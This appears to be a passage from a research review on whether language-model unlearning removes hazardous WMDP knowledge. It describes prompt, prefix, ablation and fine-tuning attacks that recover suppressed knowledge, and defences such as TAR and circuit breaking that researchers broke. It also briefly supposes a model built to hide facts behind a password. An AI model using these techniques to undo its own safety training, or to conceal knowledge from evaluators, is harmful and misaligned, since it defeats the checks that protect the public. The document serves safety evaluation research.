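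RMU's scores doubled almost entirely because of the answer format. The best prompt raised Zephyr's score from 14.6% to 29.3%, but Łucki and colleagues had already measured 29.9% for the same public model without a special prompt, by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters instead of having the model write one. The reworded question made the model answer more often, but not more accurately. RMU was somewhat more vulnerable in a separate experiment, in which Doshi and Stickland used Wikipedia articles to make the models unlearn biology in general. Five worked examples raised Llama's score from 13.6% to 37.6%, compared with 69.6% for the original model.

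RMU left the WMDP knowledge in Zephyr's weights, although about two dozen ways of asking had failed to elicit it. When Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the unlearned model on ordinary web text, its biology score rose to 65.7%, within a point of the original. Web text is less closely related to biology than the retain set that Łucki and colleagues used, so this result strengthens the case that the fine-tuning text need not be about the lost subject, at least when there is plenty of it.

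### Why methods and answer formats give different results

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (June 2025) reused many of these prompts to test eight unlearning methods. They scored each model by the answer letter it wrote, by the probabilities it assigned to the four letters, and with probes on its activations.

Changing the prompt substantially reversed the unlearning for only one method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). A Zephyr model unlearned with ELM scored about 30% on the biology questions, and putting meaningless filler text in another language before each question raised this to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so the filler recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The effect also appeared in three other models unlearned with ELM, which scored between 47% and 59% with the same filler. Format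 can't explain the rise, because the ELM model already answered with a valid letter about 90% of the time without the filler. The probes also found the correct answers much more often with the filler, which suggests that it stopped the model from detecting a forbidden subject.

RMU's score by letter probability stayed between 27% and 33% across about twenty versions of the questions. It wrote a valid letter for only 37% of the unaltered questions, and it was right on 39% of those. On the rest, its most probable letter was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. RMU's small margin above chance therefore comes from the questions it could still answer normally, presumably those on which the noise was weak or absent.

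Jang and colleagues conclude that output format explains many of the recoveries earlier researchers reported. This fits Doshi and Stickland's results for RMU well, but not their results for LLMU on Llama. Jang and colleagues are wrong to also conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly. Łucki and colleagues used directional ablation to fully restore the biology score of the same public Zephyr model that Jang and colleagues tested. Resistance to twenty handmade prompts is an advantage against casual users, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

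The methods differ because they block answers at different points. RMU corrupts the activations while the model reads the question, and a translation or a poem about the same subject still triggers this corruption. Other methods let the model work out much of the answer and suppress it later. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found evidence of both patterns in public models that had unlearned the WMDP cybersecurity material. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the methods that look best on the usual test rely on a trigger that disrupts the model when it reads about cybersecurity. NPO and gradient ascent instead suppress the answer near the output. This agrees with the logit lens results, which showed more correct answers in the middle layers of the NPO model than in those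 of the RMU model.

Late suppression makes the answer format especially important, because training may have made the model bad at choosing a letter without affecting how it rates the answers. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared each model's probabilities for the full text of each option. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct text first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the 23 scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. A model that ranks the correct text first may still be unable to explain it, but a low score on letters alone is poor evidence that the model has lost the material.

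### The Microsoft and UMass study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), released in August by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reports recovering supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. eSecurity Planet reported the figure at the start of December in *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), a day after Microsoft Research published its announcement, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026).

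Gupta and colleagues taught a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of them. They tested the results with 40 questions, each asked in eight styles, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. A second language model reworded the prompts that failed, and a third scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

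By this measure, prompts recovered the facts in 72.8% of tests with NPO and 84.3% with RMU, the highest of the four. The model that had unlearned nothing reached 87.5%. Some replies clearly recovered the facts, because nobody could guess them from the questions. One reproduced, almost word for word, a sentence about how an author's parents had shaped his style, and another named the literary prize an author had won.

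The overall percentages are much less certain, since the threshold of 0.2 is low and the judge makes mistakes. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the judge was wrong about three. In one, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that invented occupations for an author's parents. In another, a correct answer scored 0.190 and counted as a failure. Some answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovery is the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti, and the name itself suggests the correct answer, Kuwait City.

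The paper gives no success rate for a model that had never seen the two biographies, which would show how often guesswork and a lenient judge produce a "recovery". It is also unclear how much the elaborate prompts contributed, because the most direct prompting style already succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of tests. Format mattered here too, as multiple-choice prompts succeeded least often, in 45% to 70% of tests. Plain translations of the questions into seven languages revealed answers only 2.95% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues measured this by word overlap and warn against comparing the two figures directly.

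None of this tests hazardous knowledge. The model learned the biographies through brief fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them, whereas it would have picked up virology from many scattered texts during pretraining. Forty questions about two people are also a much narrower target than a field of biology. Gupta and colleagues say their findings need testing on real information before anyone generalises from them. Their attack comes from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which also reports high recovery rates on WMDP biology questions for some methods, but used a prompt-writing model that knew each correct answer. The 84.3% from Gupta and colleagues measures partial disclosure about fictional people, so it can't be compared with the 53.9% that Łucki and colleagues measured on WMDP.

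## Recovery, new learning or a misleading score

When an attack raises an unlearned model's score, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along. The attack may also have taught the model the answers, or the model may have become better at multiple-choice tests without regaining any biology knowledge. Counting answers rules out teaching in the smallest fine-tuning attacks, but it works less well for larger ones and can't rule out better test-taking.

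### A formal definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would change if the fact were different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world where it dates from 1949, and where a developer trains a model on that world's texts and then makes it unlearn the founding year. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the finished weights which world the model came from. The weights still vary with the randomness of training, but not with the answer. In symbols,

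I(U(θ); Y) = 0

θ stands for the weights after training, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. Suppose some procedure could read the right year from the unlearned weights 90% of the time. At most 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the mutual information would be at least 0.53 bits, and the fact would still be partly in the model.

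The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that has rough information about what the organisation does can rule out a founding date a million years ago, even if it was never trained on the actual date.

Nobody can check the definition directly, because that would mean training many models in worlds with different facts. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate how much information remains by attacking the model.

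### Training on some facts and testing others

They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, and split them at random into a training group, T, and a test group, V. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and then measures its accuracy on V. If unlearning only created a general tendency to withhold such facts, training on T should reverse that tendency for V too. Training on T should not teach the model the facts in V, because knowing the year of a coronation doesn't help it infer the year a video game came out.

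An attack can train on many more facts when the facts are independent. If they overlap, researchers have to keep the fine-tuning set small to avoid giving away the test answers, and a failed attack may mean only that the training was too brief. Deeb and Roger could train on 628 facts and test on 157. They ran each experiment twice with different test groups, which left a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points.

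| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with different subjects in T and V | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions with little overlap | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning just before unlearning |

WMDP-Deduped excludes near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code does. The filter was deliberately strict and kept 785 of 3,260 questions.

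Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; and training on sentences that state wrong answers as fact. All three trained the model on plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed merely by disrupting the test format. They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

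For knowledge from pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88% of accuracy with every method. This is not the same measure as gap recovered:

recovery rate = V accuracy of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ V accuracy of the original model after the same training

Suppose the original model scores 65% after this training and the unlearned model scores 57.2%. The recovery rate is the second score divided by the first, or 88%. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 38%. If we count only points above 25%, the unlearned model has regained about 80% of the original's knowledge. Dividing by the original model's score after the same training is still sensible, since practice with the question format can help both models.

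The retain loss apparently did not limit how well the methods worked. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25% on the Years dataset, accuracy on V was still high after the attack. They also attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr and recovered most of its lost accuracy. Roger (2024) concludes in a companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, that current methods are much closer to refusal training than to removing information.

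Deeb and Roger also tested whether the attack could recover facts known to be present. They trained only the first half of Llama's layers on invented birthdays, until the model answered 98% correctly. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was supposed to lose but was still 82% on those it was supposed to keep. Training on T brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back up to 83%.

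Later researchers have used the same test on other models. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, RMU lowered the biology score of Llama-3.1-8B from 64.0% to 26.7%, and the attack raised it to 49.8%, recovering 62% of the gap. That is a smaller share than in most of the earlier experiments, but RMU had badly damaged the model, cutting its MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) blame the high recovery rates on the 5% damage that Deeb and Roger allowed. In their own runs, once the loss on retained text had risen by just 0.1%, an attack mostly reversed any further unlearning. If they are right, the 88% applies to a particular set of methods and settings, and is weak evidence about whether removal is possible.

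### Facts taught just before unlearning

The results were very different on Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, so the explanation is tentative.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the many experiments that use invented people, including the Microsoft and UMass study, because a method that passes such a test could easily fail on knowledge from pretraining.

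As a control for Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger took a Llama model that had never been trained on the names and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but chance could easily produce the difference, given that each test group had only 157 questions and the best result was chosen from many settings. Training on T therefore taught the model almost nothing about V. The same check was not possible for WMDP-Deduped, which tests real knowledge, because Llama's pretraining data included biology.

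The dataset also shows that a small flaw can change the result. In an early version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the unlearned facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

A low score on V would not prove removal, as they acknowledge. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that training on T would recover only the facts in T. In a discussion below his post, Roger describes a worse possibility, a model built to resist fine-tuning and to output its facts only when the prompt contains a password. The test would indicate that the facts had been removed even though the weights still contained them all.

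One commenter had the opposite worry, that perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a hole so distinctively shaped that a little fine-tuning would let the model fill it in. Roger replied that an attacker could probably use the hole too in that case. The formal definition supports his reply, because a hole whose shape depends on the answer still carries information about it.

### Can an attack supply the answers?

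*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular attacks may put into a model the information they appear to recover.

Researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 fictional authors that many unlearning experiments use. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before these authors were invented, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had no knowledge of the authors to recover. The questions must contain patterns that carry over from one author to another, perhaps including names that hint at a birthplace.

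Their other target was the optimised prefix that raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9%. The prefix was 100 tokens long, and each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold roughly 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. The prefix therefore had room for the answers it appeared to recover. (A prefix would need even less room in practice, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right.)

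But having room for the answers does not mean that the prefix contained them, since the search for it used only six benchmark questions.

Feng and colleagues also tried to show injection directly. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model and seven questions to search for a prefix. Putting the prefix before the questions raised the score of the ordinary version of that Llama from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary version had not unlearned anything, so the 14-point gain could not come from undoing unlearning.

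The gain might still have come from knowledge the model already had. Small models often do badly on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the subject, and a good prefix can help with those problems. The experiment would have been more informative with a second prefix from a model that had not memorised the test, or with a target model that knew no biology. It shows that a prefix can raise a score considerably without reversing any unlearning, but it does not show that the prefix contained answers.

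### How the answer format changes the verdict

The same prefix almost stopped working when Feng and colleagues changed how the model had to answer. The RMU model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when they judged the answer text it generated. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap between scoring methods, particularly against NPO. Letter scores returned to the original model's level, while scores based on the probability of each answer's text did not. Changing the format can also favour the attacker, as it did when Shone and Dunlap compared answer texts instead of letters.

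Feng and colleagues also compared the methods using a memorisation test, which searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given answer. They tested the original Zephyr and versions unlearned with RMU and NPO on 100 questions from each WMDP subject. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, both methods reduced the success rate slightly. When that letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced it greatly. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU still reduced the success rate, but NPO raised it above the original model's. A researcher's conclusion about which method was better could therefore depend on which task they used.

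*Leak@k* (2025) uses another format, which adds a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose this option for 12.4% of WMDP biology questions, the RMU version for 62.5% and the NPO version for 94.2%. The paper treats these rates as evidence that NPO removes the knowledge effectively. That doesn't follow, because a model trained to refuse would choose the same option even if it still had the knowledge.

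The format of the fine-tuning text also matters. Feng and colleagues needed fewer examples to reverse unlearning when the examples matched the format of the unlearning data, whether multiple-choice questions or running text. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that similar sentence form speeds recovery. An attack can therefore fail only because the attacker chose the wrong kind of text.

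Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much information an attack could add and set a limit on it. They also ask for results in several answer formats, including written answers, because people will use the model in different ways. Finally, they recommend treating memorisation tests as evidence only when a model fails them. A model that still reproduces a text from a very short prompt has not unlearned it, but one that doesn't may still retain the text. They tested few methods and used only academic benchmarks, so their results show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

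### WMDP questions that need no biology

Some WMDP questions are easy to answer without the knowledge they are supposed to test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They then gave three large models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or about 32% of the test. A model that got these right and guessed on the rest would score about 49%. Some of these questions require some knowledge of biology, however, because only one option is a true statement and the model has to recognise it.

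O'Brien and colleagues built two harder subsets for their study of filtered training data. The "robust" subset leaves out the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The "cloze" subset has 1,076 questions. For each one, evaluators calculate the probability that the model assigns to the text of each option as an answer, adjusting for length, and never show it the options together. This subset excludes questions that only make sense with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above". The table shows accuracy in percent for some ordinary models.

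| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |

Llama scores 26 points lower on the cloze subset than on the full test. The harder format probably causes some of that drop, because a model may store a fact without giving the benchmark's exact wording a high probability.

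Test-taking shortcuts, such as choosing the longest option, can make recovery look larger than it is. RMU's noise stops a model from using the options properly, so an RMU model that scores close to 25% has lost these shortcuts as well as its biology knowledge. An attack that removes the noise restores both. Sondej and Yang found signs of this in cybersecurity, where the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which their attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions.

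Deeb and Roger's test has the same weakness on WMDP-Deduped, since training on T could teach a model to prefer long answers in V. But the options in Years are all dates, so a model can't use their length to pick the right one, and the recovery rate there was also at least 88%.

Another problem is that the forget set may not cover the test questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget sets that Li and colleagues supplied for the longer words in each correct answer. It found at least one match for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. The model therefore probably learned the answers to much of the cybersecurity test from material that unlearning never targeted. If such an answer returns after an attack, the method has failed as a safeguard, but the result is weak evidence about whether the method removes the material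 it targets.

### Which earlier recoveries hold up

These objections are weakest against directional ablation of RMU, which involves no training or added prompt. The ablated model scored 64.7%, 10 points more than a model ten times its size scored when given only the answer options. Shortcuts also contributed to the original Zephyr's 64.4%, so the attack restored a mixture of knowledge and test-taking skill, like the original model's.

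The ten-example result for RMU, 61.6%, is also too high for shortcuts to explain, and the attack did not train the model on multiple-choice questions. When O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of such training by fine-tuning two of their models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, scores on the robust subset rose by only about 2 points. Their models' earlier training had already included many such questions, so the effect might be larger for a model trained on fewer.

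Scores between about 45% and 55% are weaker evidence, because a model could reach them with shortcuts alone. The RMU model after pruning (54.0%), the DPO model after ablation (50.7%) and the NPO model after ten examples (52.7%) all fall in this range. These models probably did regain some knowledge, but the scores don't show how much. The RMU model's 53.9% with the optimised prefix is the weakest evidence, because it is also in this range and almost disappeared when the model had to write its answers.

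Among the experiments with invented authors, Hu and colleagues' recovery of book titles is good evidence of real recovery because they ran the same attack on a model that had never been trained on those authors. The 84.3% result from Microsoft and UMass has no such control. The comparisons with retrained models are also good evidence, since the attack gave both models the same new information.

### Six unlearned versions of Llama

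A small project published on an online forum in 2026 applied several of these checks to six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had unlearned the WMDP biology material by a different method. The methods were RMU, NPO, variants of these two designed to survive fine-tuning (ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU), gradient difference (GradDiff), and IDK-AP, which trains a model to say that it does not know. The original Llama scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

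The project first tested whether the models were simply refusing to answer. It searched each model for a refusal direction and found a clean one only in ILU-RMU. Deleting that direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not improve biology accuracy, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Unlearning blocks the knowledge by some mechanism other than refusal, at least in this model.

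Next, the project used Arditi and Chughtai's method to estimate the direction that unlearning had added, then deleted it. As controls, it deleted random directions and a matched direction, neither of which produced a significant recovery. Finally, it fine-tuned all six models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and gave the original Llama the same training for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent.

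| Method | Biology before fine-tuning | Biology after ablation | Biology after maths | MMLU before and after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | No confirmed gain | 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | No confirmed gain | 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |

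New learning is an implausible explanation for RMU's rise to 69.5%, because school mathematics contains no virology. The score is also far above what shortcuts alone would give. This result strengthens the ETH Zurich result, where the harmless examples were still about biology.

Some of the other gains mean less because unlearning had damaged the models' general abilities. The GradDiff model scored no better than guessing on MMLU's general questions, and fine-tuning repaired its MMLU and hazardous-knowledge scores together. The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote incoherent text on any subject, so a higher letter score from them is hard to interpret as knowledge.

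The project also had the models write out their reasoning for a sample of questions whose answers had changed after ablation, then judged whether that reasoning supported the correct option. It did in 40% of the sampled answers for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, the text failed to support the chosen option, contradicted it or made no sense.

The project also sampled questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, and only 63% (RMU) and 60% (ILU-RMU) of those answers had sound reasoning. Much of the bad reasoning therefore comes from damage that unlearning did to the model, not from the way ablation restored the answers, so it would be wrong to conclude that more than half of the recovery was fake.

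The samples were small, with percentages all consistent with groups of 30 answers. At that size, a figure of 40% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the difference between 40% and 63% could be chance. An even smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern, but the person judging the answers knew which model had written them. The project is more useful for showing how letter scores can mislead than for estimating by how much.

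### Controls for a convincing test

The most valuable control is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. If its score rises as much as the unlearned model's, the models are learning the answers from the attack, or the attack is exploiting the test. This control is easy to run with invented facts, and the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues now make it possible for biology. *UNO* (2025) shows that the result can depend on the data. In tests on image generators, models that had unlearned a type of handwritten digit regained it less readily than a model retrained without it. With celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained the lost feature more readily than the retrained one.

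Researchers should also attack the original model, to measure how much the fine-tuning or prompt helps a model that has unlearned nothing. Sham attacks, such as deleting a random direction or adding an unoptimised prefix of the same length, test whether any disturbance of that size would raise the score. If the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts, researchers can fine-tune the model extensively without teaching it the answers.

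The scoring needs similar care. Results on the robust and cloze subsets would show how much of a recovery depends on shortcuts. MMLU scores before and after the attack help distinguish recovered biology knowledge from a general repair of the model's abilities. A grader who doesn't know which model wrote each answer should score a sample of written answers, along with answers the model could still give after unlearning.

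A claim that knowledge has been removed rests on failed attacks, so it needs one more control. Researchers can deliberately hide facts in a model, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays, and check that their attack recovers them. If the attack can't recover the hidden facts, its failure on an unlearned model is no evidence that the knowledge is gone.

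## Unlearning built to withstand fine-tuning

RMU and NPO train a model to score badly on hazardous knowledge but don't account for the effects of further training. From 2024, several teams tried to develop methods whose effects would survive fine-tuning. Other researchers then attacked the resulting models, usually more thoroughly than the methods' inventors had.

### Training against simulated attacks

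Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, rehearses the attack during training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe two stages. The developer begins with an unlearning method much like RMU, which turns the model's activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. Next, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much hazardous knowledge the copy shows, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will show less. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

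total loss = S(A(θ)) + λ × R(θ)

θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack. S is low when the attacked model is still uncertain about hazardous text, R is low when the unattacked model still behaves normally on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose two versions of a model both score 26% on the biology questions, but after the same short attack one scores 60% and the other 32%. An ordinary unlearning loss doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the current weights. TAR's loss is lower for the version that scores 32%. However, a model trained this way may resist only attacks similar to the simulated ones. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 "adversaries" and claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights.

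Representation Noising (RepNoise), also from 2024, pushes activations on harmful questions and answers toward random noise at every layer. In the paper that introduced it, a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, redirects a model's activations on harmful text. RMU pulls those activations toward one random target. Circuit breaking sets no target and only requires them to stop pointing where they pointed in the original model:

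loss on harmful text = average of max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t)))

Here h(t) and h₀(t) are the same vectors as in RMU's loss. The cosine similarity starts at 1 because the two models are initially identical, and the loss reaches 0 once the vectors are perpendicular. Like RMU, the method uses a retain loss.

The method's main purpose was to stop jailbreaks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the best jailbreak defences for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues later added it to models trained on filtered text. But its loss, like RMU's, depends only on the current weights, so there is little reason to expect the method to survive fine-tuning any better than RMU does.

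### Small changes that broke TAR and RepNoise

Qi and colleagues reran the published tests on the models that the inventors of TAR and RepNoise had released. They did not test circuit breaking. (Three of them, Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson, had also worked on the ETH Zurich study.)

Random variation between runs was enough to break both defences. The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates (step sizes for updating the weights) they tried, the worst run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks from the original paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and the other raised the biology score to about 45%. In the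 reruns, the best of five runs of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the score before unlearning.

The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the TAR developers' training code with a widely used library, and when they changed the training schedule. The schedule mattered because the TAR-protected model's gradients were very large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the team suspects that the resulting updates wrecked the model. If so, a low score after the attack would reflect a broken model, which an attacker could discard. Routine measures to stabilise training removed most of the effect, and the attack then succeeded consistently.

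Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that LoRA, the lightweight form of fine-tuning that most hobbyists use, largely broke TAR. But their main table gave the average over 28 adversaries, of which only 2 used LoRA and 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single biology dataset. That average is a poor measure of security because an attacker can choose whichever attack works.

These attacks trained on the forget set, so their results don't show whether the knowledge had survived in the weights. Qi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the TAR model on its own retain set, and it regained most of its biology score. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples similarly restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions, so both methods had suppressed knowledge they were meant to remove.

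Qi and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge from the first released TAR model without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% in the usual test format, but over 45% when they used its normal chat format and took the answers from its written replies. After finding that biology texts had accidentally been included in the retain set, Tamirisa and colleagues released a second version. This version no longer had the chat-format weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Both versions had also lost a great deal of general ability. The table gives results in percent.

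| Test | Original Llama-3-8B | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

A model that can no longer do school mathematics is not a realistic product, no matter which attacks it withstands. The TAR models also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests (last row), perhaps because TAR training had eroded their earlier refusal training.

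Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which modifications a defence is meant to resist, then test it with attacks designed specifically against it. They ask for repeated runs with different random seeds, several measures of safety, and a broad check of what the model can still do. They also want reports to emphasise the worst result over the average.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

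The re-evaluation covered two defences, while Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the activations or weights. They saved eight versions of the model while training with each method and added the public TAR model, for 65 models in all.

To choose the best version from each method, they calculated an unlearning score:

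unlearning score = (drop in WMDP score − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP score − 25%)

The general ability score is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on the conversation test MT-Bench. RMU lowered the biology score by 44 points and the general ability score by 6, so its unlearning score is (44 − 6) / 45, or 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

The table gives the biology accuracy, in percent, of each method's best version. LAT adds training against disturbed activations, and PB&J is based on projecting activations.

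| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
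| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

Circuit breaking has the best unlearning score, and prompt attacks raised its hazardous-knowledge score by only 2 points. Tampering raised it by 40 points, closing 91% of the gap with the original model. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its score on MT-Bench, which measures conversational ability, had fallen from 78% to 12% of the maximum.

The fine-tuning attacks also used only 16 steps and 128 examples at most. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 points. That is over 300 more correct answers, far more than a model is likely to have learned from one update.

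### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has tried

Tampering tests might also be useful to a company that never releases its weights. Its testers can't try every prompt, and an attacker may think of ones they missed. Che and colleagues propose testing models with attacks stronger than real users could mount, much as engineers design a bridge for heavier loads than they expect it to carry.

They checked this by using the five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unforeseen ones, since no defence had trained against them. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. What fine-tuning recovers is therefore a cautious, though not infallible, upper estimate of what prompts can recover.

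Tampering success is a much looser guide to how well prompts will do. For circuit breaking, tampering reached 66% and prompts only 28%. Milder tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely across the 65 models. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation between forecast and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. The evidence is limited because most of the 65 models are successive versions from the same eight training runs. Fine-tuning also outdid prompts on nine models trained to refuse, but nine were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

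### Varying the learning rate

Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, later helped to show how much such results depend on the learning rate used for fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (February 2026) attacked nine unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, including ones made with TAR, RepNoise, circuit breaking and NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation. They fine-tuned each version at five learning rates and counted the steps until it passed 60% on the biology questions.

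No unlearning method in the comparison withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the attacker tried a few learning rates. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine models were still below 60% after about 500 steps, and TAR had reached only 31%, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a durable defence. At the third-lowest rate, all nine passed 60%, after 30 to 90 steps on average. A tenth model, pretrained on filtered text, also failed, but only at the highest rate.

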